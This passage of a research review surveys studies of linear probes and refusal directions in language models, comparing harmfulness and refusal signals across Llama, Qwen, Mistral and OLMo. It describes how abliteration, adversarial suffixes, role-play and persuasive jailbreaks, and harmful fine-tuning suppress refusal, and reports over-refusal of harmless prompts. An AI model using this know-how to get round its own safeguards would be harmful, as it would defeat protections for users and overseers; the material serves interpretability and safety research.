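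A probe can keep working after the direction between the harmful and harmless averages has turned. Suppose a probe reads only the first number of a hidden state, and the two averages differ by (4, 0) in the base model and by (4, 2.3) in its successor. The direction between them has turned by 30°, but the first number still separates the classes by 4, so the probe works as well as before if the requests scatter around their averages as they did in the base model. If the difference had turned by 30° without growing, the first number would separate the classes by only about 3.5, a loss of about 13%. Tsatsos estimates that the base probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, somewhat more than the measured angles alone would predict.

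A probe that still works after distillation could be reading harmful intent or only a sensitive topic. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, and distillation turned them about as much as the probes' directions, so a probe that read only topic might survive just as well. Distillation can also preserve a probe's ranking of requests but make its threshold less accurate. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding harmless prompts on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

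### Same topic, different request

Schwarz kept the topic fixed by using 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject and in a similar form. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it after a break-in. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each by hand.

He followed Llorente-Saguer's recipe closely, fitting mean-difference directions on AdvBench and Alpaca requests. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests. The broad test below compares other AdvBench requests with XSTest's harmless prompts. The remaining columns cover his main set of 70 pairs. The Llama and smaller Qwen models are abliterated.

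| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
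| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in most pairs, but still blocked most of the legitimate requests. This is because the score depends mainly on the topic, and intent shifts it only a little. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 10 and a legitimate request for malware analysis scores 8, while a request for help with tax fraud scores 5 and a legitimate tax question scores 3. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold low enough to catch the tax fraud also blocks the malware analysis, and AUROC over the four requests is only 0.75.

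A better threshold helps only partly. When Schwarz chose thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers fitted on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

These probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found rates of 40% to 80%. Different training data and thresholds could explain the conflict. Phrasing might also contribute, because AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest mainly of questions. A probe that had learned AdvBench's style would leave XSTest's questions unflagged even if it couldn't tell harmful intent from a sensitive topic. Whatever the cause, a low false-alarm rate on XSTest does not guarantee that a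 probe will leave legitimate work on sensitive subjects unflagged.

Word-count classifiers fitted on the same broad data fell to AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, close to guessing. The probes stayed at 0.701 or above, so they had learned something from the broad data about the requested action that word counts don't capture.

Schwarz also fitted new probes on the pairs themselves, for three of the models. These reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. The hidden states therefore do contain enough information to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. However, a classifier fitted on the pairs' word counts reached 0.955, so much of the probes' success may come from differences in vocabulary.

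More varied training data may be the most practical remedy. Schwarz collected a separate set of requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted directions on 3,008 of them, correcting for how the hidden states scatter. Two such methods, neither fitted on any of the pairs, caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they flagged 5% to 14% of the harmless requests but sometimes caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. These methods also used other layers and ways of combining tokens, so the results may not be due to the data alone.

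The "wall" in Schwarz's title is thus a limit of particular probes, not of what a model represents. He set strict criteria for it in advance. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed evidence. He concludes that broadly trained probes detect risk but can't judge context. That seems right for a simple probe with a single threshold, and it is consistent with using a probe as a first filter.

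Probes on larger models may be less likely to mistake a sensitive topic for harmful intent. Between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, AUROC on the pairs rose from 0.812 to 0.860, and the number of harmless requests flagged fell from 57 to 48. But only the smaller model is abliterated, and Schwarz considers five models too few to establish an effect of size.

### Asking the model about the request

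A model may classify a request correctly even when a probe on its hidden states gets it wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four datasets. Llama 3.1 8B classified 99.5% of the HarmBench requests correctly, while the probe fitted on that model with ForbiddenQuestions detected only 7.5% of them.

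A model may therefore understand requests well even when a probe performs poorly. The high scores on direct questions don't prove that it does, because the requests came from datasets like those that word counts separate almost perfectly. Asking about the cleaned requests or Schwarz's pairs would have been a harder test.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) combined the two approaches. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and then read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The model discards the instruction before writing its real reply, so the user sees no difference.

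To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared it with six other suffixes of controlled length. One was an irrelevant fact about the ocean, another was an instruction to read the message carefully, and a third was a request for a decision with no answer format. Two were requests to classify the message by grammar or length. The last was a request to classify the message as A or B, with no explanation of the letters.

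The tests covered 13 benchmarks and three models. Nine benchmarks contained malicious requests, including direct harmful instructions, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and four contained ordinary harmless ones. For each test, David and Fomin left the test benchmark out of the fitting data and ranked its malicious requests against one shared pool of harmless requests. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no suffix.

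| Suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign suffix raised AUROC by almost 0.04 on Llama and by 0.03 on Gemma, but hardly at all on Qwen, whose probes were already accurate. Meaningless labels worked about as well as meaningful ones, so the gain in AUROC can't depend on telling the model to look for malice.

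Meaningful labels did improve detection at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llama's probe caught an average of 30.9% of malicious requests with no suffix, 22.5% with the A-or-B suffix and 50.5% with the malicious-or-benign suffix. On both Llama and Gemma, meaningful labels outperformed meaningless ones on all nine malicious benchmarks. David and Fomin trust the direction of this result more than its size, because measurements at such a strict threshold are noisy.

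It is unclear whether the suffix reveals a judgement the model had already made or causes the model to make one. The suffix comes after the user's words, so it leaves their hidden states unchanged. Anything the suffix exposes must come from information already in those states, but the model may combine that information into a judgement only because of the suffix.

The evidence is mixed on whether a suffix makes an existing signal easier to read or prompts the model to make a new judgement. On Gemma, adding any suffix, even the fact about the ocean, made a simple malicious direction transfer much better between kinds of attack, with AUROC rising from 0.74 to about 0.93. This suggests that the suffix provides a better place to read an existing signal. On Llama, an irrelevant suffix didn't help, but naming the classes raised the catch rate sharply, which suggests that the model makes the judgement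 when prompted. David and Fomin suggest trying the same suffixes with a property unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If those probes also improved, the instruction to classify would be making requests easier to read in general rather than drawing on the model's safety training.

A monitor can use the signal whichever explanation is right. The difference matters for explaining failures, because a judgement that appears only after a suffix isn't evidence that the model recognised the harm while answering normally. The test also does little to distinguish detection of a sensitive topic from detection of harmful intent. Its harmless pool draws heavily on ordinary chats and instructions, so better topic detection could produce the same gain, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

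### One direction or many

The idea of a single harmfulness direction assumes that the model represents forgery, racial hatred and weapon-making in a partly shared way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the source of the employment-scam heat maps described earlier, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes used each layer's attention output, which gave slightly better results than the residual stream.

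The probes' mean accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same sources as the training data, but 0.65 on new data. The new data consisted of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems, and a request counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was high in most layers. Accuracy on HarmBench was high in the middle layers but lower in the earliest and latest ones.

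The 0.90 is rather uncertain. Each probe had ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, with a tenth of the data held out for testing. If Shah and colleagues split the data by prompt, they tested each probe on two prompts. If they split it by token, the test tokens came from prompts also used to train the probe.

The 55 directions were nearly the same. Shah and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best account for a set of vectors. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length in every layer but one. The model might have a general representation of harm, but the similarity could also come from the data. All 55 probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless class, and their harmful prompts all came from one dataset, so any difference in style between the two sources would affect every probe and make the directions similar.

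The highest-scoring words fit the explanation that the probes detect something other than harmful intent. On a separate set of prompts, the weapons probe in layer 16 and the data theft probe in layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". A few top words do match the subject, such as "terrorism" for weapons, but the place names and news vocabulary that the two probes share are hard to describe as a concept of harm.

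The model also stores whatever separates the two sources in more than one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and fitted a new probe, mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new directions were similar to one another, though less so than the original ones, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of the total in every layer.

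In David and Fomin's measurements on Gemma 4, the number of malicious directions appears to depend on the token position. Without a suffix, the directions from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.18, which makes them almost perpendicular. At the end of a classification suffix, a few tokens later, the average for the same requests was 0.90, which makes them nearly a single direction.

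## How the harmfulness signal differs from the refusal signal

Most of the probes described so far were trained on harmful requests that chat models usually refuse and harmless ones that they usually answer. A direction fitted to such data could track whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or a mixture of the two. The best-known direction in this field comes from comparing the same two kinds of request, and researchers often took it to be the model's representation of harm.

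### A single direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions at a token after the user's text. When they removed this refusal direction from the hidden states, as abliteration does permanently, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. They also tried adding it:

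h′ = h + αr

where h is a hidden state, r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. With the direction added, the models refused harmless instructions.

The two interventions don't show that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, or that removing it makes a model treat a harmful request as harmless, although later work often assumed both, according to Zhao and colleagues. Cutting the wire between a smoke detector and its siren stops the noise, and putting a current through the wire starts it, but the wire doesn't detect smoke. Likewise, the refusal direction could carry a decision that the model has based on something else.

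The data can't separate harmfulness from refusal either, because the model refuses nearly every harmful instruction in the contrast. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Requests on which harm and refusal come apart

For Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that each model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Many of the harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench. The harmless requests came from XSTest and included "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy.

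The researchers read hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the chat template. They chose these positions because, as noted earlier, models refuse less often without the template's closing tokens. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of ordinary refused harmful requests (μRH) and of ordinary answered harmless ones (μAH). They then scored each of the unusual requests with

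s(h) = cos(h, μRH) − cos(h, μAH)

The score is a hidden state's cosine similarity to the average for refused harmful requests minus its cosine similarity to the average for answered harmless requests. If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the refused harmful average, and a negative score means the opposite. The table shows each group's average score.

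| | End of the instruction | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answered | With refused harmful requests | With answered harmless requests |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | With answered harmless requests | With refused harmful requests |

In all three models, requests grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by whether the model refused at the end of the template. Grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later ones in Llama 2. The researchers also scored the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only position where, in every model, accepted harmful requests fell on the harmful side and refused harmless requests fell on the harmless side.

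Some requests don't follow the averages. In Llama 2, many but not all of the harmful requests that the model answered had a positive score at the end of the instruction.

The two positions may also have used different requests. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the answered harmful requests had to come largely from SORRY-Bench. For the end of the instruction, the appendix suggests that the researchers could also use requests that a model answered only when the template tokens were missing. Some of these would come from the same datasets as the refused harmful requests, which alone would bring them closer to the average for that group.

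### The reply inversion experiment

The grouping is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, where they added a direction to the hidden states as the model ran to see how the reply changed. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and answered requests at the end of the template.

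The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. This test can't show how the directions differ, though, because a model would refuse whether a direction made it represent the request as harmful or triggered a refusal directly.

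The researchers therefore changed the question so that harm and refusal would lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked whether the instruction could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Helpful replies often begin with "Certainly", while "No" resembles a refusal. So a direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", and one that represents only refusal should push it towards "No".

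| | Expected if the direction represents harm | Expected if it represents only refusal | Result for the harmfulness direction | Result for the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, direction added | Changes to "Certainly" | Stays "No" | Changed to "Certainly" | Mostly stayed "No" |
| Harmful request, direction subtracted | Changes to "No" | Stays "Certainly" | Changed to "No" | Did not change to "No" |

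These results are for Qwen2, and they were similar for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question. The researchers had to adapt the wording to each model, however, because some models answered the original instruction instead of the question. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly", as expected from a direction that controls whether a reply sounds willing.

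This is causal evidence because the request stays the same and only the hidden states change, so the intervention must have caused the new answer. The grouping experiment, by contrast, compared different requests, which could differ in many ways besides harm. The opposite answers also make it unlikely that one direction is just a weaker copy of the other, because a weaker copy would move the answer the same way by a smaller amount.

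Harmfulness directions also vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues fitted both directions for each category in a set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Subtracting this category's harmfulness direction turned 100% of the answers about its requests into "No" at the best layer. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning instead changed only 32%, and subtracting an average over all categories changed 52%. The model seems to represent partly different kinds of harm but refuse them in much the same way.

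### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could work by weakening either signal. Zhao and colleagues scored successful jailbreaks on both signals. They averaged the score s over all layers, at the end of the instruction for harmfulness and at the end of the template for refusal.

Jailbreaks that add a string of characters found by automated search, or that place the request inside a role-play template, generally lowered the refusal score but often left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. A detector built on the harmfulness score still flagged 91% to 100% of the successful jailbreaks with added strings, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasive ones. It flagged every successful role-play jailbreak on the two Llama models and 53.5% of them on Qwen2. The difference between strings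 and persuasion makes sense because an added string leaves the original request in place, while persuasion replaces its words.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B. Persona prompts kept the harmfulness signal but lowered the refusal signal, and requests disguised as computer code lowered both. When another language model had repeatedly reworded a request, the harmfulness signal was negative and the refusal signal was raised, but Llama still complied. A high refusal signal therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal. This result conflicts with one of the paper's summaries, in which successful attacks suppress the refusal signal. In Qwen2.5 7B, persona prompts and reworded requests had moderate to high values for both signals, so these attacks are harder to tell apart than in Llama.

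Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful instructions without any jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then began to comply with other harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed.

The refusal signal also persisted after this training, which complicates the idea that the token at the end of the template represents only the model's decision. In the fine-tuned models, the researchers measured how the hidden states at that token differed between harmful and harmless instructions, both of which the model now accepted. Adding this difference to the hidden states for harmless requests still caused many refusals, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. If these hidden states reflected only whether the model would refuse, they should have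 been the same for both groups.

### What refusal depends on in OLMo 3

Even if the two signals are separate, the refusal decision might still depend on the harmfulness signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo 3 7B and also asked whether refusal depends on the model's wider moral judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's funds honestly. He ran both requests in each pair and copied hidden-state information from one run into the other near the end of the template, a technique called patching. He then measured how far patching moved the projections on the refusal direction and on a judgement direction, which separates hidden states before an approving moral judgement from those before a disapproving one.

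He then copied only the part of the information that lay along k moral directions, derived from stories and statements about right and wrong. For each score, the result is a fraction:

R(k) = change after copying only k moral directions / change after copying everything

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement score | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal score | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

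Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. Copying only a harm direction, taken from the end of the instruction, reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, which is similar to that 0.25 limit given the uncertainty. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and hardly at all on the rest of the moral information.

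The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, the other two-thirds must come from something else. The comparison between judgement and refusal is also uncertain with 42 pairs. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap in the table, and the interval for a related measure of the same contrast runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The ceiling is better supported, because it appeared in separate batches of 23 and 19 pairs.

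Removing the refusal direction from OLMo cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed its accuracy on moral judgements by only 0.02, so the model didn't need that direction to make these judgements. OLMo may not be typical, though, because it refused only a quarter of the time even with the direction intact.

The other families differ. The table shows how much of the full effect each partial copy reproduced.

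| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Judgement, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, the moral directions affected refusal as much as they affected judgement. Removing the refusal direction also lowered moral-judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. This suggests that refusal and judgement overlap in Llama in a way they don't in OLMo. The Qwen result rests on 19 pairs and is inconclusive.

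In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the refusal direction points more towards harm than towards other moral content. This is only a correlation, because Reblitz-Richardson ran no patching test on the model. The model's refusals also depended on its visible reasoning. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and inserting an argument that a request was acceptable made it answer six of ten harmful ones.

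The two signals also seem to arise at different stages of training. In OLMo's base model, Reblitz-Richardson measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests near the end of the template and found that its cosine with the final refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81°. Llorente-Saguer took harmfulness directions from the words of the request, and these turned much less between base and tuned models in three of four families. The studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that a model can largely separate harmful requests from harmless ones before it learns to refuse them.

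### How the two directions change with depth

Chua and colleagues compared the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction with the refusal direction at the end of the template, at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 of 32 and dropped between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the model and rose at the last layer.

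A study of only one layer in Llama could therefore conclude that the model has one signal if it used layer 12, or two if it used layer 27. Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. They describe the separation as clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen, which seems inconsistent with the low cosines they report for Qwen elsewhere in the paper.

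They reasoned that an attack has to suppress only one signal if the two can vary separately, so a model might be safer if both rose together. Their training method, HARC, measures p_harm, the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. It also measures p_ref, the matching cosine for refusal at the end of the template. The loss for a harmful request is

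max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both should reach. If m is 0.3 and a jailbreak produces 0.4 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages both signals. The method adds similar terms for the first 32 tokens of the reply, trains on written refusals to harmful requests, and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless ones.

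The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. The success rate is an average over four kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Version | Successful attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
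| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC made both models refuse more attacks and fewer harmless prompts, which is an unusual combination. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were also much closer together in the layers that HARC targeted. But the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show that bringing them together caused the improvement. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, HARC penalized changes to answers to harmless requests, which could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. Its loss also pushes each signal up on harmful requests and down on harmless ones without comparing the two, so the gain in safety might come from a stronger refusal signal alone.

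The method helped least against requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These requests had produced little of either signal, so training had little to strengthen. Anyone who can retrain the model could also undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

HARC provides one of the few results on size. Chua and colleagues scored each layer by how distinct the harm and refusal directions were and how well each matched its counterpart in the reply. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B overlapped when plotted against relative depth, so the larger model showed no sign of merging the two directions. Training the 70B model reduced the success rate of code-disguised attacks from 68.8% to 24.2% and the rates for the other three kinds of attack to below 1%. Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters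 and consider the effect of size unknown.

### Whether the choice of token explains the difference

Reading hidden states at two tokens can produce two directions even if the model represents only one concept. Chua and colleagues used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both of their prompt directions and changed only the token. The low cosine between the directions therefore can't show that one represents harm and the other refusal. The 73° angle between Llorente-Saguer's two directions can't show this either, because they also came from the same requests.

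In GPT-OSS, the harm and refusal directions can look nearly identical or very different depending on the token used. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 when he fitted both directions at the end of the instruction, but only 0.16 when he compared the harm direction with a refusal direction from a later token. The two directions were fitted on overlapping data, so a high cosine at the same token is unsurprising. The 0.977 also comes from rescaled hidden states, which may explain part of the gap. Still, someone who saw only the 0.16 would probably conclude that the model represents harm and refusal separately.

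Researchers don't use the term "refusal direction" consistently either, so two papers that disagree about it may have measured different things. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) fits the direction on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, while Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts. The 2026 paper then compares the direction with the hidden state at the last token for Qwen3 8B and at the fifth token from the end for Llama 3.1 8B.

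A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they have different effects on the model, even when both are measured at the same token. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

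The relevant experiments compare the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The best known is reply inversion, but its comparison is flawed because the two directions were added to different sets of tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template at the end. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they added it only to the instruction.

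When both directions were applied only to the instruction, the harmfulness direction changed the answers and the refusal direction didn't. This comparison favours the harmfulness direction because that direction came from the instruction. When the refusal direction is applied everywhere, it may push the model so strongly towards the word "No" that it hides any change in the model's judgement of harm. Reply inversion is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects that judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't.

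The experiment has also replicated only partly. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it initially flipped 23%, but none in a stricter test that used a random direction of equal length as a control. He bases the causal claim on the Qwen result.

Removing a direction avoids pushing the model towards a particular word. In OLMo, the same removal ended refusals but left moral judgement almost intact, so a difference between tokens can't explain the result. In Llama, removal damaged both. A difference between tokens can't explain the OLMo patching result either, because each copy affected refusal and judgement scores read at the same token. Both tests concern moral judgement in general, though, which isn't quite the same as recognising a harmful request.

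In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted parameters, a method that doesn't require choosing a token. Deleting at most 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, yet the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. This separates recognising harm from producing harmful text, but not from refusing.

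A more direct test would vary only the harmfulness of the request, keeping the model's behaviour and the token measured fixed. Two results come close to this, but they disagree. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Siu and colleagues in which the difference between refused harmful and refused harmless requests, taken at the end of the template, may not be effective at causing refusals. That fits a refusal signal separate from the harm signal. But in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the difference between accepted harmful and accepted harmless requests at the same token did cause refusals. Light fine-tuning may have left a refusal signal in place that the model no longer acted on, or the harm signal at that token may itself trigger refusal.

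To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to fit a harm direction while holding behaviour fixed and a refusal direction while holding harm fixed, both at each token. They would then add each direction to the same tokens at the same strength, with random directions as a control. None of these studies has done this at any model size. For now, the evidence that harm and refusal directions have different effects is fairly good in Qwen and OLMo models and weaker in Llama, and the angles between directions add little to it.

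## When a model recognises harm and still complies

If harm and refusal are at least partly separate signals, a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. Showing that this happens is easier than measuring how many of a model's harmful answers it explains, which requires sorting those answers by whether the model recognised the request as harmful.

### Splitting the failure rate

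Suppose a model receives a set of harmful requests and recognises a share r of them. It answers a share aM of the requests it misses and a share aR of those it recognises. The share it answers overall is

F = (1 − r) × aM + r × aR

The first term counts recognition failures and the second counts execution failures. The same equation can be written as

F = aM − r × (aM − aR)

This form shows that better recognition reduces failures only if the model answers recognised requests less often than missed ones. If refusal didn't depend on recognition, aM and aR would be equal and r would make no difference.

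The table gives an invented example, with failures counted per 100 harmful requests. Each model answers every request that it misses.

| Invented model | Requests recognised | Recognised requests answered | Recognition failures | Execution failures | All failures | Execution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 10% | 20 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| Large | 95% | 10% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |
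| Large, with better execution | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 49% |

Between the first two rows, total failures fall by almost half, but execution failures rise slightly in number and grow from 29% of the total to 66%. Both models answer 10% of the requests they recognise as harmful, but the large model recognises more of them, so it has more chances to fail in this way. The model in the third row fails to act on its recognition half as often, yet execution failures still make up a much larger share of its total than of the small model's.

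The number to compare between model sizes is aR. Most failures of large models could be execution failures even if large models are no worse than small ones at acting on what they recognise.

Researchers have to estimate r with a probe, and its mistakes put some failures in the wrong column. Suppose a probe detects only 80% of the requests that the large model in the second row recognises, whether or not the model answers them. It will detect 7.6 of the 9.5 execution failures, and the other 1.9 will be counted as recognition failures, which lowers the execution share from 66% to 52%. A probe that responds only to sensitive topics has the opposite effect. If it flags all 100 requests, every failure will be counted as an execution failure.

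### Signals that survive compliance

Zhao and colleagues' results on jailbreaks and fine-tuning suggested that a model's internal harm signal can persist when the model no longer refuses. Liu, He and colleagues ran a larger study, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), on seven open chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe at each layer on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model had written anything.

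Liu and colleagues also reworded harmful prompts to make the models more likely to comply. This cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. The probes could still detect something about the prompts that the models no longer acted on.

It is less clear what the probes detected. Their harmful training examples were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images from the web, and their harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by a language model. The researchers matched the structure of the two sets but not their origins, and explicit imagery is only one kind of harm. In Qwen3 4B, the classes were already strongly separable after the first layer. Attention has combined information from different tokens only once by then, so the separation more likely reflects vocabulary or style than intent.

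The probes also did much worse on a varied collection of tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic examples. A detector that combined several layers classified about 84% of these correctly, but its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 across six models. Accuracy can be high despite a low AUROC when one class is much larger than the other. The probes were small neural networks, so their accuracy doesn't measure linear separability. Liu and colleagues say their results don't imply that a model understands malicious intent.

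They also argue that refusal is overridden in the last layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden states of the original and reworded prompts stayed about equally similar through the middle layers, then diverged sharply after layer 25 of 28. This is weak evidence about where the decision occurs. The last layers prepare the next token, and refusals usually begin with different words from helpful answers, so the states would diverge there even if an earlier layer had already determined whether the model would refuse. To locate the decision, researchers would have to change the hidden states at different layers and see which changes restore refusal.

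Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that when four small models answered harmful requests under attack, those requests had average harm-probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as requests the models refused. As Kwon acknowledges, part of this result was inevitable. The attack acted on the reply, while the probe read a hidden state that the model had computed before the reply began. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so nothing in the reply could have changed that reading.

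The high scores show that the models had registered something about these requests before they answered, but the scores would be just as high if the signal disappeared at the first word of the reply. The rewording experiment avoids part of this problem because it changed the prompt that the probes read, so their scores could have fallen. It also ended before the reply, though, so it doesn't show whether the signal persists while a model writes a harmful answer.

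To test whether a model still represents a request as harmful while complying with it, researchers need hidden states from the reply itself. Mitra (2026) took such readings in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but later wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Readings from the reply are also harder to interpret, because once a model has written a paragraph of harmful instructions, a probe may respond to that paragraph rather than to the model's representation of the request. The first few tokens of the reply are probably the best place to look, because they contain little harmful text.

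### Recognition that is absent or inactive

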